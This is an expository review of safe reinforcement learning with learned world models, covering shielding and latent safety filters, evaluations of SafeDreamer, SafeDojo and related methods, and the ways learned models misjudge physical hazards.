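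Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, therefore add a condition on the model. If its probabilities for the next state are off by at most d in total variation, a real and an imagined trajectory diverge with a probability of at most d per step, or nd over n steps. The violation probabilities then differ by at most nd. Allowing half of ε for this error and half for sampling gives

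d ≤ ε / (2n) and m ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / ε²

For ε = 0.05 and 30 steps, the shield needs 2,952 trajectories and a model whose next-state probabilities are off by at most 0.083 percentage points. The 2023 paper allows twice this model error, apparently because its proof omits a factor of two. This limit on model error has to hold in every state, which Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge may require exploring the whole state space thoroughly.

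They state the condition as a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ε²/(2n²), which is 0.0000045 nats with their settings, and argue that DreamerV3's training reduces an upper bound on this divergence. But DreamerV3 stops reducing that bound once it reaches 1 nat, more than 200,000 times the permitted value. The actual divergence may be smaller, but the training objective does not ensure this.

### When the policy and the shield pull in different directions

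The first tests of AMBS used five Atari games with rules such as not crashing the car. In all five, AMBS had fewer violations during training than either plain DreamerV3 or a Lagrangian version of it. In a martial-arts game, plain DreamerV3 had 427,476 violations and AMBS had 10,936. The reduction was much smaller in a racing game, from 167,933 to 132,147. Each figure comes from a single run. Avoiding harm probably also helps the score in most of these games.

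In Safety Gym, reward and safety conflict more often, and the shield alone gave highly variable returns. Goodall and Belardinelli suspect that the two policies kept counteracting each other, with the task policy heading for a goal behind a hazard, the backup policy braking, and the task policy setting off toward the hazard again. To prevent this, they subtracted predicted cost from the task policy's training objective. The table compares five-run averages for this version and for a Lagrangian agent similar to an early SafeDreamer.

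| Safety Gym task | Shield and penalty: return | violations in training | Lagrangian: return | violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, easier goal task | 17.3 | 9,354 | 19.2 | 24,996 |
| Point, harder goal task | 10.6 | 29,720 | 15.8 | 52,157 |
| Car, easier goal task | 8.9 | 11,423 | 11.2 | 28,639 |

Violations were 43 to 63 per cent lower and returns 10 to 33 per cent lower. The comparison includes no agent with the same fixed penalty but no shield, so it is unclear how much of these reductions is due to the shield. In a longer run of ten million frames, the version in the table appeared to become unstable, while two versions with more elaborate penalties did not.

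*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) and *RECREG* (2026) continue the work on shielding. *RECREG* deals with regular safety properties, a class of rules about sequences of events.

### Testing whether any action can still prevent harm

AMBS predicts whether the task policy will lead to a violation, but not whether the backup policy could still prevent it. It may therefore interrupt a manoeuvre that the backup policy could easily have corrected later, or intervene when the violation is already unavoidable.

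Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, identifies the states from which even the best actions end in failure. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, by Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, applies it inside a world model. A classifier gives each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the state is a failure. The safety value is

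V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

As in PROCO, the value V depends on the worst future moment, which here is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it takes the best available actions. Suppose the current margin is 2. If the robot brakes, the next margins are 1, 0.3 and 0.5, and if it drives on, they fall to −1. V is then 0.3, and the state is safe. If braking instead took the margin down to −0.2 at any point, V would be −0.2 and the state would be irrecoverable, even if the margin rose again afterwards.

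A neural network learns V in advance from imagined trajectories. At run time, the filter predicts one step ahead and allows the proposed action if V(z′) is above a small threshold. Otherwise, a safety policy takes the action estimated to give the highest V.

In one simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In a sequence where the blocks fell, V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. The classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they were down. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the share in which blocks fell from 36 to 20 per cent and raised the success rate from 64 to 80 per cent. A filter based on SQRL, with an ordinary risk critic, was much harder to tune. With a risk threshold of 0.1, blocks fell in 28 per cent of trials. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduced this only to 22 per cent, and the arm failed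 to finish the task in 70 per cent of trials.

Nakamura and colleagues also had a real robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles. Their world model learned from 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed the arm picking up the bag and spilling sweets. One task policy had learned by imitation from bags that were secretly sealed, so it lifted the bag by the wrong end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of one sweet. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The image encoder probably recognised the new bags well enough, while the dynamics model had never learned how they bend.

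### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

A latent filter can prevent only failures that its world model can predict. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose world model was trained on no examples of the car entering a certain forbidden rectangle. When the model simulated the car driving in, it wrongly predicted that the car would be in a safe place elsewhere, so the route looked harmless.

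Their filter, UNISafe, adds an ensemble of networks that predict the next latent state. It measures their disagreement u, leaving out the randomness that each network predicts, and changes the margin to

min{ ℓ(z), κ(u_max − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. A single step with u above u_max now counts as a failure, however confident the later predictions are. This helps with the drift that Berger and colleagues found, but not if the networks agree on a wrong prediction from the start.

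Seo and colleagues set u_max by conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to choose a threshold with a known error rate. For each of 100 held-out trajectories in a block-pulling task, they found the level of u that 95 per cent of the steps stay below, then set u_max to the 96th smallest of these levels. A new trajectory from the same source has at least a 95 per cent chance of keeping at least 95 per cent of its steps below u_max. This limits false alarms but not the number of dangerous steps the filter misses, because nobody has examples of the unfamiliar situations to calibrate with.

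The task was to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the share of trials that failed.

| Task policy and blocks | No filter | Original latent filter | UNISafe | Unfinished with UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, standard blocks | 41% | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Imitation policy, standard blocks | 44% | 51% | 15% | 28% |
| DreamerV3, varied blocks | 52% | 49% | 22% | 14% |
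| Imitation policy, varied blocks | 58% | 62% | 31% | 31% |

The original filter made the imitation policy less safe in both settings. If the model overrates the backup action, overriding can be worse than using no filter. UNISafe reduced failures and raised the success rate in every row. In the first row, however, it overrode 38 per cent of actions, compared with 7 per cent for the original filter.

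Accounting for uncertainty helps most when recordings of failures are scarce. In a simulated driving test with no unsafe recordings, the original filter classified states with a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent, no better than chance, while UNISafe reached 84 per cent. With 1,000 random trajectories added, many of them unsafe, both reached 97 per cent.

The hardware test used the game Jenga, in which a player pulls blocks from a tower. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had brought the tower down. It fell in 82 per cent of replays with the original filter and in 8 per cent with UNISafe. These figures measure only whether the tower stayed up, so an arm that never moved would have got a perfect score. In a separate demonstration, a person using UNISafe could still tilt and extract blocks.

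If even the backup action is too uncertain, UNISafe can halt the robot and call for a human. Halting is reasonable for an arm at a table, but a drone in flight cannot simply stop.

### A recovery plan that still makes progress

Most backup policies ignore the task. In model predictive shielding (MPS), the backup policy may simply brake the robot. Before each action, the shield simulates that action followed by N steps of braking. If the simulation ends with the robot safely stopped, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, it brakes at once. The robot stays safe because every action it takes leaves it able to stop, but it may halt in front of an obstacle it could have driven around.

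*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) adds a planner that looks for a better recovery than braking. The planner chooses actions that maximise the reward over the next few steps plus the task policy's estimate of reward after that, provided braking would still work from every state along the way. If it finds no such plan, the robot brakes as before. Each override also adds a large penalty to the training data, so the task policy learns to avoid situations that trigger the shield.

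On 13 benchmarks, the new method needed 76 per cent fewer overrides than MPS and achieved 29 per cent higher return. The task policy learns from both the penalty and the planner's detours, so the gain reflects better training as well as better recoveries. As the planner looks further ahead, the gap between its recoveries and the best possible ones shrinks exponentially, but computing time also grows exponentially.

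To prove safety, Banerjee and colleagues assume that the dynamics are deterministic, that the shield can simulate them exactly, and that a backup policy works from the starting state. A gremlin that turns at random would break the first assumption, and a world model learned from camera images would break the second.

### Overrides compared with penalties

A policy trained with a penalty needs no extra computation when it acts. AMBS generates 7,680 imagined steps per decision, about a sixth of what SafeDreamer's planner uses. The latent filters need much less computation because they learn V beforehand. The one in the Skittles test ran 15 times a second.

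A filter is also easier to reuse than a penalty, which has to be part of each policy's training. Nakamura and colleagues used the same filter to protect a human operator and two different policies. However, a new constraint requires learning V again.

In principle, a filter reduces performance less because it intervenes only near danger, and it did not reduce the performance of the well-trained Skittles policy. But a policy trained without the filter may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects. Both AMBS and the method of Banerjee and colleagues needed a penalty in training to deal with this.

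The main drawback of an override is that it depends on the backup policy. In AMBS, this policy starts untrained, and Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the method offers few guarantees early in training, when accidents are most likely. They suggest using a ready-made backup where one exists, such as braking in a car. Using a penalty instead avoids the need for a backup, but then nothing corrects the policy's mistakes.

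A filter may also make the same mistakes as the policy it checks. Wang and colleagues warn that shared representations and data can cause components to fail together. In AMBS, the task policy, the cost model, the critics and the backup policy all use the same model state, so none of them can respond to an obstacle missing from that state. A brake triggered by a separate distance sensor would not depend on the model state, though it could react only to hazards that the sensor detects.

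## What SafeDreamer and its successors achieved in tests

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer mainly on five camera-based tasks in Safety-Gymnasium. In four of them, the Point robot had to reach goals (in an easier and a harder version), push a box, or press buttons among moving obstacles. The fifth was the easier goal task with the Car robot. They trained each agent in five runs of two million steps, then switched off learning and averaged its reward and cost over ten episodes of 1,000 steps.

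BSRP-Lag, the version with a trained policy, earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3 per cent less cost. On box pushing and the easier goal task with the Point robot, SafeDreamer also matched the reward of DreamerV3, which ignores cost. Huang and colleagues knew of no earlier algorithm that had reached nearly zero final cost in Safety-Gymnasium from camera images alone.

No version of SafeDreamer was best on every task. The planner OSRP earned more reward among moving obstacles, while BSRP-Lag was better at pushing the box. Cao and colleagues call BSRP-Lag the best of the three versions and used it as the baseline for FOSP.

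Huang and colleagues also compared BSRP-Lag with DreamerV3 on two racing tasks. In Car-Racing, the agent receives a cost of 1 for every step in which the car skids. In FormulaOne, the agent sees the track from the driver's position and has to reach a goal without touching barriers or fences.

| Task | SafeDreamer: reward | cost | DreamerV3: reward | cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | 763.1 | 0.04 | 775.1 | 580.1 |
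| FormulaOne | 25.3 | 0.43 | 32.2 | 56.36 |

SafeDreamer's reward was less than 2 per cent below DreamerV3's in Car-Racing but 21 per cent below it in FormulaOne. DreamerV3 is not designed to be safe, so these results don't show whether SafeDreamer is better than other safe methods. Ma and colleagues' CAP had a cost of 0.4 in its own Car-Racing test, but its reward was about 22, which suggests that the test used a different episode length or scoring.

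In the driving simulator MetaDrive, BSRP-Lag reached its destination in all ten test drives, at an average cost of 2.2. PPO with a penalty in the reward arrived in 72% of drives, at a cost of 14.1. SafeDreamer's policy had learned to stop when traffic ahead was dense and to drive on when it cleared. A cost of 2.2 means the car still spent about two steps of each drive in a collision or off the road. Training and testing used the same road, and only the positions of the other vehicles changed.

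### Whether the comparison was fair

Huang and colleagues gave the baselines a cost limit of 2, although LAMBDA and Safe SLAC came with settings for a limit of 25. A common limit is reasonable, because training with a limit of 25 gives no incentive to bring an agent's cost much below 25. But Huang and colleagues left most of the two methods' other settings unchanged, and these may not suit a limit of 2.

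SafeDreamer's actual target was also stricter than 2, because BSRP-Lag compares the limit with the sum of cost returns instead of their average. LAMBDA might have had a lower cost too if its target had been stricter, so the 94.3 per cent figure probably overstates the benefit of SafeDreamer's design.

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* shows that lowering the cost limit can have unpredictable effects. Its summary describes PPO-Lagrangian as less safe and less rewarding at a limit of 2 than at 25, but its figures are more mixed. At the lower limit, reward fell on six of seven tasks and stayed at zero on the other. Cost fell on four tasks and rose on three, including the button task, where it went from 33.6 to 43.7. A baseline's high cost at a limit of 2 is therefore weak evidence of what it could achieve with better settings.

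The choice of cost limit also affects the ranking. Huang and colleagues rank agents that meet the limit by reward. They use cost only to separate agents that exceed it, or to compare how quickly agents with similar rewards became safe. LAMBDA's published policies met a limit of 25 on every task, so at that limit LAMBDA might have ranked about level with SafeDreamer. But most real applications would need far fewer than 25 unsafe steps per episode, which is a good argument for testing at a limit of 2.

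Huang and colleagues also changed the inputs. They gave the robots a rear camera as well as a forward one, to provide more information for planning. All agents in the comparison had the same views, but their scores aren't comparable with those in the original LAMBDA paper. In the two tasks without a camera, Huang and colleagues changed the list of measurements to make it easier to model, and SafeDreamer calculated cost from its predicted observations. It therefore used knowledge of what counts as a violation, while the model-free baselines had to learn this from the costs they received. However, Huang and colleagues made the comparison fairer by enlarging the model-free baselines' networks from two layers of 64 units to four layers of 512.

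### What ten clean episodes establish

Suppose a finished policy has no violations in ten test episodes. If its true share of episodes with a violation is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰. At p = 26 per cent, that is still about 5 per cent, so ten clean episodes cannot rule out a violation in one episode out of four at the usual 95 per cent confidence. After n clean episodes, the upper bound is

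p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clean episodes | 95% upper bound on episodes with a violation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that a policy violates the constraint in fewer than one episode in 1,000 takes about 3,000 test episodes without a violation. If one violation occurs, it takes about 4,700 episodes. In a simulator, 3,000 episodes are three million steps, 1.5 times as many as SafeDreamer used in training. On a real robot, they would take 50 hours at one minute per episode.

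Five runs with ten clean episodes each make 50 in total, but the bound of 5.8 per cent then applies to the average of the method's policies, and one of the five could be much worse than the others. The MetaDrive result is similarly uncertain. A car with a true arrival rate of 72 per cent, the rate measured for PPO, would complete all ten drives about 4 per cent of the time.

Later work uses more test episodes. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, averages the cost of each final policy over 128 episodes and counts the policy as safe if the average is below 25. This many episodes is enough for a fair estimate of average cost, but too few to support claims about rare accidents.

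### Later tests of SafeDreamer

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* also compares SafeDreamer with its own method, SPOWL, after five million steps. Both agents received measurements instead of images. Training cost is the average per 1,000 steps over all of training, so it can be compared with the final cost of an episode.

| Task | SafeDreamer: reward | final cost | training cost | SPOWL: reward | final cost | training cost |
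|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, easier goal task | 12.0 | 10.3 | 16.0 | 26.9 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| Point, harder goal task | 5.2 | 0 | 22.1 | 13.7 | 4.8 | 28.0 |
| Point, box pushing | 12.5 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Point, buttons | 0.1 | 0.3 | 15.9 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 26.9 |
| Car, easier goal task | 6.6 | 0 | 12.7 | 31.3 | 1.0 | 11.3 |
| Doggo, easier goal task | 1.1 | 0 | 26.0 | 19.0 | 0.3 | 28.6 |

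SafeDreamer's final cost was close to zero on four tasks, but its reward on those tasks was low, and on the button task it earned almost no reward. On the other two tasks its cost was well above 2, with a spread about as large as the average, so a few bad runs may explain the high averages.

Training cost was much higher than final cost. On the harder goal task, SafeDreamer's final policy had no cost, but the agent took about 110,000 unsafe steps while learning it. This figure is hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' description of their agents as behaving safely from the beginning of training. SPOWL's training cost was even higher than SafeDreamer's on four of the six tasks.

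An agent can avoid violations during training by learning only inside a world model. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) reports no unsafe steps for policies trained this way, while a model-free agent drove on the grass for about 50,000 steps as it learned a car-racing task. The zero count covers only policy training, so it excludes any violations in the data used to build the world model.

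SafeDreamer did much better in Huang and colleagues' own tests without a camera than in the SPOWL researchers' tests. Huang and colleagues had changed the measurements and calculated cost directly, and a version without these changes could well do worse. The SPOWL researchers also had more reason to tune their own method than to tune SafeDreamer.

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) tested BSRP-Lag with camera images and a cost limit of 25. The paper's own agent, ActSafe, learns several recurrent world models and adds the disagreement between them to the predicted cost. It first explores situations in which the models disagree, then maximises reward. A barrier penalty, which grows as predicted cost nears the limit, is meant to keep every policy used during learning within that limit.

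Each agent first collected data for 200,000 steps without having to be safe. As, Sukhija and colleagues then measured its cost throughout training, using 50 episodes for each estimate. BSRP-Lag generally did worse than both ActSafe and LAMBDA on safety and reward, whereas Huang and colleagues had found that it did better than LAMBDA. ActSafe had much lower costs than LAMBDA but earned slightly less reward.

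The difference in limits may explain part of the reversal. SafeDreamer may also have been less well suited to the number of training updates per real step, which As, Sukhija and colleagues fixed for all agents. The method of enforcing the limit is a more likely cause than the world model, because ActSafe used an older world model design than SafeDreamer. When As, Sukhija and colleagues replaced ActSafe's barrier with an augmented Lagrangian, which BSRP-Lag also uses, ActSafe no longer stayed within the limit throughout training.

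ActSafe's barrier and its allowance for disagreement also helped agents stay safe when conditions changed. Yarden As, Bhavya Sukhija and colleagues trained agents in one simulation for 300,000 steps, then altered the robot's motors and the floor's damping. Without these two features, agents did not always stay safe after the change.

Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, still call SafeDreamer state of the art on short Safety Gym tasks. They also developed SPOWL, so their two papers are not independent assessments. They argue that methods with a single policy become less safe and less successful as tasks get longer. Their agent, ITES, therefore splits a long task between two policies. One picks a nearby subgoal that is safe according to a cost model, and the other learns to reach it.

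To train the second policy, ITES predicts a random number of steps ahead and checks only whether the last predicted state is safe. Adding up predicted costs over the whole trajectory made training less stable and the agent less safe, which Gorbov and colleagues attribute partly to accumulating prediction errors. They report that ITES consistently stayed within its cost limit on long navigation and manipulation tasks and had a much higher success rate than existing safe methods.

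### SafeDojo: robots that follow instructions

SafeDreamer has to learn each task separately. *SafeDojo*, from June 2026, uses a world model to improve vision-language-action (VLA) models, which control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. It starts from OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA model with seven billion parameters, that has been further trained on collision-free demonstrations.

SafeDojo's world model is a video generator with 14 billion parameters. It learns from 1,500 simulated recordings for each group of four tasks, half of them with collisions. The policy then trains entirely inside this model:

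1. Starting from one image and instruction, the policy makes 16 attempts at the task. For every eight actions, the world model generates eight video frames, and the policy continues from there.
2. A classifier estimates from each frame whether the task is complete. The average of these estimates is the attempt's reward, r.
3. A small safety network estimates the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step. The average of the 16 highest probabilities is the attempt's cost, c.
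4. Within the group of 16 attempts, SafeDojo subtracts the average from each r and c and divides by the standard deviation. This gives Aʳ and Aᶜ, and the attempt's score is Aʳ − ηAᶜ.
5. The policy becomes more likely to repeat the actions of attempts with high scores. The Lagrange multiplier η rises if the average cost is above 0.2 and falls if it is below.

Averaging only the highest probabilities makes the result more sensitive to short collisions. In an attempt of 240 steps, four steps of certain contact would raise the average over all steps to only 0.017, but would raise the average of the 16 highest probabilities to 0.25, which is above the limit.

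Dividing by the standard deviation in step 4 removes the scale of the differences between costs. In a group of two, costs of 0.01 and 0.02 would give nearly the same scores as costs of 0.1 and 0.9. When all attempts are safe, the policy may therefore respond to noise in the safety network's estimates.

The multiplier η also has little time to adjust, since the policy receives only 20 to 100 updates. With a learning rate of 0.05 and the predicted cost of 0.101 at the selected point in training, one update would lower η by only 0.005. The starting value matters much more. On one task, the share of attempts that succeeded without a collision was 38 per cent with a starting value of 0.1, 58 per cent with 0.2 and 26 per cent with 0.6. In a separate test on this task, keeping η fixed changed the share only from 48 to 46 per cent, so in practice η works much like a fixed penalty.

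### SafeDojo's results

SafeLIBERO, the simulated benchmark, has 16 tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate with an obstacle in the way. The obstacle is near the object to be picked up at Level I, and farther away but on the arm's path at Level II. None of the methods saw the Level II arrangement in training. The main measure is the safe-success rate, the share of episodes in which the arm completes the task without touching the obstacle.

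*SafeDojo* compares six other methods, all based on the same VLA model. AEGIS corrects actions at run time using the geometry of the scene. SafeVLA is a model-free method with a cost constraint, and PPO maximises only reward. WMPO and WoVR train in a world model without a safety constraint. Each table cell gives the percentage of tasks completed, followed by the safe-success rate.

| Method | Level I | Level II | Real robots |
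|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 52.1 / 39.0 | 52.1 / 43.4 | 20 / 10 |
| AEGIS | 32.4 / 28.5 | 33.1 / 30.5 | 18 / 16 |
| PPO | 54.1 / 39.9 | 52.1 / 43.3 | 36 / 14 |
| SafeVLA | 54.3 / 45.0 | 56.5 / 49.5 | 40 / 36 |
| WMPO | 60.6 / 44.9 | 55.8 / 46.1 | 52 / 18 |
| WoVR | 50.6 / 37.6 | 50.1 / 44.0 | 66 / 22 |
| SafeDojo | 64.5 / 53.3 | 57.0 / 49.6 | 76 / 70 |

SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA at Level I is too large to be due to chance, but at Level II there is practically no lead (49.62 against 49.50 per cent). The results for single tasks are all multiples of 2 per cent, which suggests 50 episodes per task, or 800 in total. The gap at Level II would then be a single episode.

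The safe-success rate combines task completion and safety, so it can rise without any reduction in collisions. Averaged across individual tasks, SafeDojo's arm touched the obstacle in 27 per cent of Level I episodes and SafeVLA's in 29 per cent. Most of SafeDojo's advantage in safe-success rate at Level I came from completing more tasks. At Level II, SafeDojo made contact slightly more often than SafeVLA, in 26 per cent of episodes against 24. Its contact was shorter, however, averaging 11 steps per episode against SafeVLA's 16. AEGIS had the fewest episodes with contact at both levels (19 and 12 per cent) but completed only a third of the tasks.

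SafeDojo also trains a separate policy for each task, while WoVR trains one for each group of four tasks. This probably gives SafeDojo an advantage over WoVR, though not over WMPO, which also trains one policy per task.

The results on real Franka arms are more impressive. Each method had ten trials on each of five tasks, one of which used two arms, with a box placed in the robot's path. SafeDojo completed 35 of 50 trials without touching the box, compared with 18 for SafeVLA. WoVR completed almost as many trials as SafeDojo but touched the box in two thirds of its successful ones. SafeDojo needed 50 collision-free demonstrations per task to adapt to the real arms, but no recordings of real collisions.

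With 50 trials, the 95 per cent interval for SafeDojo's safe-success rate is about 56 to 81 per cent. It doesn't overlap with SafeVLA's interval of 24 to 50 per cent, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The published figures for the real arms don't show how often failed trials involved a collision.

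## How learned models misjudge danger

Many of the systems in these tests still had collisions, but a collision count does not show which fault caused them, and each fault needs a different repair. If the wheeled robot hits a pillar, its recordings may have included no examples of late braking, the pillar may have dropped out of the model state, or the planner may have failed to use a correct warning.

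Wang and colleagues divide the path from data to accident into six stages:

| Stage | How it could lead to the collision |
|---|---|
| Data and observations | The recordings contain no late braking |
| State and memory | The model state loses the pillar once it is out of view |
| Dynamics and imagination | The model predicts too short a braking distance |
| Evaluation and planning | The cost function leaves out pillars, or the planner ignores a predicted collision |
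| Action and control | The brakes respond late |
| Feedback and update | Retraining on mislabelled data makes the predictions worse |

Wang and colleagues assign a failure to the earliest stage at which safety-relevant information becomes wrong. If the robot underestimates its braking distance because the recordings contain no late braking, the fault lies in the data. To apply this rule, an engineer needs records of the observations, the model state, the alternatives the planner considered and the action the robot actually carried out. Without these records, Wang and colleagues leave the cause open, because the collision alone does not identify it.

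### Recordings in which everyone survives

In Xue and colleagues' tests, offline methods became unsafe when the recordings they learned from contained no violations. The same gap affects world models for self-driving cars. Driving datasets contain dangerous moments, but almost all end safely because the drivers brake or swerve in time.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests what two video-generating models, Vista and GEM, predict just before real crashes. Each model received a dashcam image and the path the car went on to take, then generated the next 25 frames. When the image was from half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in only 9 of 100 scenes and GEM in 12. In one scene, a van crossing the road vanished from Vista's video, while in GEM's the car with the dashcam came to a stop.

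In both models' predictions, the car most often avoided the crash by stopping or otherwise leaving the given path. This error is particularly bad for a planner, because the model then evaluates a safer action than the one the car will take.

The remedy was to train a new model on ordinary driving plus about 6,200 crash clips, with extra weight on the parts of the image that show other road users. The new model generated the collision in 86 of the 100 scenes. These scenes came from the same collection as its training clips, which gave it an advantage over Vista and GEM. But it also did better in a test with a real van, on footage that none of the models had trained on. A pedestrian dummy crossed the van's path in six trials, and the program had to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy had started to cross, the program chose to brake in 30 per cent of decisions when it used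 Vista's predictions and in all of them when it used the new model's.

False alarms remain a problem. The new model generated a collision in 8 per cent of harmless dashcam clips, compared with 2 per cent for Vista and GEM, and in at most 1 per cent of clips from a standard driving dataset. If one clip in 10,000 leads to a crash, even a 1 per cent rate means about 100 false alarms per crash. Half a second is also little warning, since a car at 50 km/h travels only 7 metres in that time. Drivers have filmed thousands of crashes, but there is no comparable footage for a new kind of robot.

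### Hazards missing from the model state

Even good data do not help if the model's state fails to retain information about the hazard, as happened with the block in Mootz and colleagues' maze. A camera can also show an accident clearly but give no warning of it. Kim and colleagues studied this with a robot arm that tilted an opaque bottle, either empty or full of rice. A world model trained on camera images could recognise a spill once it had happened, but for more than half of the movements that caused one, it had predicted less than a 20 per cent chance of a spill. A model that also received data from a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake only once.

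Kim and colleagues then calibrated both filters by lowering the predicted risk at which they stopped the arm. To let through about 12 per cent of spills, the camera-based filter had to stop the arm at a predicted risk of only 2 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the filter with touch. With a full bottle, both now allowed a spill in 14 per cent of trials. With an empty bottle, which was harmless to pour, the filter with touch allowed pouring in 60 per cent of trials and the camera-based filter in 18 per cent. Calibration made the camera-based filter safer, but it still could not distinguish a full bottle from an empty one. As Mootz and colleagues point out, if a safe and a dangerous situation are encoded identically, a filter that rejects one must reject the other.

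Ordinary accuracy can hide such a gap. In the hotplate experiment, a classifier that used colour images to detect overheating was right 87 per cent of the time. But most of the images showed safe states, and its accuracy averaged over the two classes, safe and overheated, was only 63 per cent. With infrared images, this average was 98 per cent.

### Errors that compound

In an imagined trajectory, each prediction is the input to the next, so an early mistake affects every later one. Suppose the model misplaces the robot by 1 cm per step, and each step also enlarges the existing error by a fifth. The total error is 7 cm after 5 steps, 72 cm after 15 and almost 12 metres after 30. Thomas and colleagues add that the wrong inputs may lie outside the training data, where the model's predictions are even worse.

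MBPO (2019) limits the build-up of prediction errors by keeping imagined trajectories short, as SMBPO and SafeDreamer also do. *Back on Track* (2026) describes training the model on its own predictions, first for one step and eventually for 16, so that it learns to continue from slightly wrong states. Neither method makes long predictions reliable, and the critic that estimates what happens after a short trajectory ends often learns from the same model.

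Optimism in predicted returns can come mainly from sources other than compounding error. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares the return predicted for each plan with the return that followed. Predictions were too high by 2.05 to 2.19 for 10-step plans and by 2.41 to 2.56 for 30-step plans, so most of the optimism was already present in short plans. The comparison is rough because the 10-step results cover more world models. According to the paper, a likely source of such optimism is the value function used at the end of each plan, because its training favoured better-than-average outcomes.

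### Confidence where data are absent

A model can also make confident but wrong predictions about situations outside its training data. One model predicted that a simulated car in an unfamiliar danger zone would move to a safe place elsewhere. Because the predicted state looks normal in such cases, a detector has to check the transition, meaning the step from one state to the next under a given action, to catch the error.

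Seo and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated car, using recordings in which it never entered the danger zone. A filter based only on the familiarity of the predicted state detected 56 per cent of unsafe states, while one based on an ensemble's disagreement about the transition detected 95 per cent. That second result depended heavily on the alarm threshold, which they had calibrated on familiar data. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced detection from 95 to 43 per cent, while lowering it by the same amount made the filter reject more safe states.

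Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations, which this kind of alarm is not designed to detect.

### A hazard the cost function omits

The world model may predict an accident correctly and still give it a cost of 0 if the cost function has no rule for that hazard. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from underestimated cost, where the cost function includes the hazard but the model predicts too low a cost. More data can correct an underestimate, but it can't add a missing rule to the cost function.

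The two are easy to confuse when a program generates the labels. On the hotplate, Kim and colleagues counted the wax as overheated when its average brightness in the infrared image passed a threshold. A small hot spot in otherwise cool wax could therefore count as safe, and a model that predicted the spot perfectly would still learn to assign it no cost. People who review imagined trajectories, as in ReQueST, may notice a hazard that the labels miss if the model generates it.

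### How planning selects the model's mistakes

A planner makes all of these errors more dangerous, because it searches for plans with attractive predictions. SafeDreamer's planner draws 500 candidates per round. Suppose 400 of them would cause a collision, and the cost model wrongly passes each of these with a probability of 1 per cent. On average, four unsafe plans pass. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

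1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

If all 100 safe plans pass as well, less than 4 per cent of accepted plans are unsafe. But the planner ranks accepted plans by reward. If cutting close to the pillar saves time, any unsafe plans that pass rank first, so the top-ranked plan is unsafe 98 per cent of the time, even though the cost model is wrong about only 1 per cent of unsafe plans. Reducing this figure from 98 to 5 per cent would require an error rate about 80 times lower.

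The cost model usually makes similar errors on similar plans. If the 400 unsafe plans form 20 equal groups, and the model passes or rejects each group as a whole, the probability that at least one unsafe plan passes falls to 18 per cent. But if any do, at least 20 pass together, and the next round of the search will concentrate on them.

A model can be well calibrated on average and still underestimate the danger of the plans a planner selects. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 plans a 1 per cent risk of collision, and exactly ten of them collide. The model is perfectly calibrated on average, but if those ten are the quickest routes, a planner that picks the quickest route will choose one of them. Work from 2019 on calibrated model-based reinforcement learning showed that inaccurate uncertainty estimates can affect planning, but Wang and colleagues point out that average calibration does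 not show whether the estimates for the selected plans are calibrated. They also describe earlier work on "objective mismatch", which found that a model with better one-step predictions does not necessarily lead to better control.

Ranking plans by predicted cost has a similar effect. If 500 plans all have a true cost of 1, and the prediction errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the lowest predicted cost will typically be about 0.1.

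Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect of selection in several published world models. They suspected that planners accidentally produce adversarial examples, which are inputs that an optimiser has adjusted until a network gives the wrong answer. In their main test, an agent had to go through a door into another room. A cross-entropy planner searched for actions whose predicted outcome was closest to an image of the goal, using 300 candidates per round. After each round, they ran the current plan in the simulator.

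The share of plans that reached the goal rose to 56 per cent after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. The predicted outcome kept getting closer to the goal throughout. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent of them, so a long search is not always harmful.

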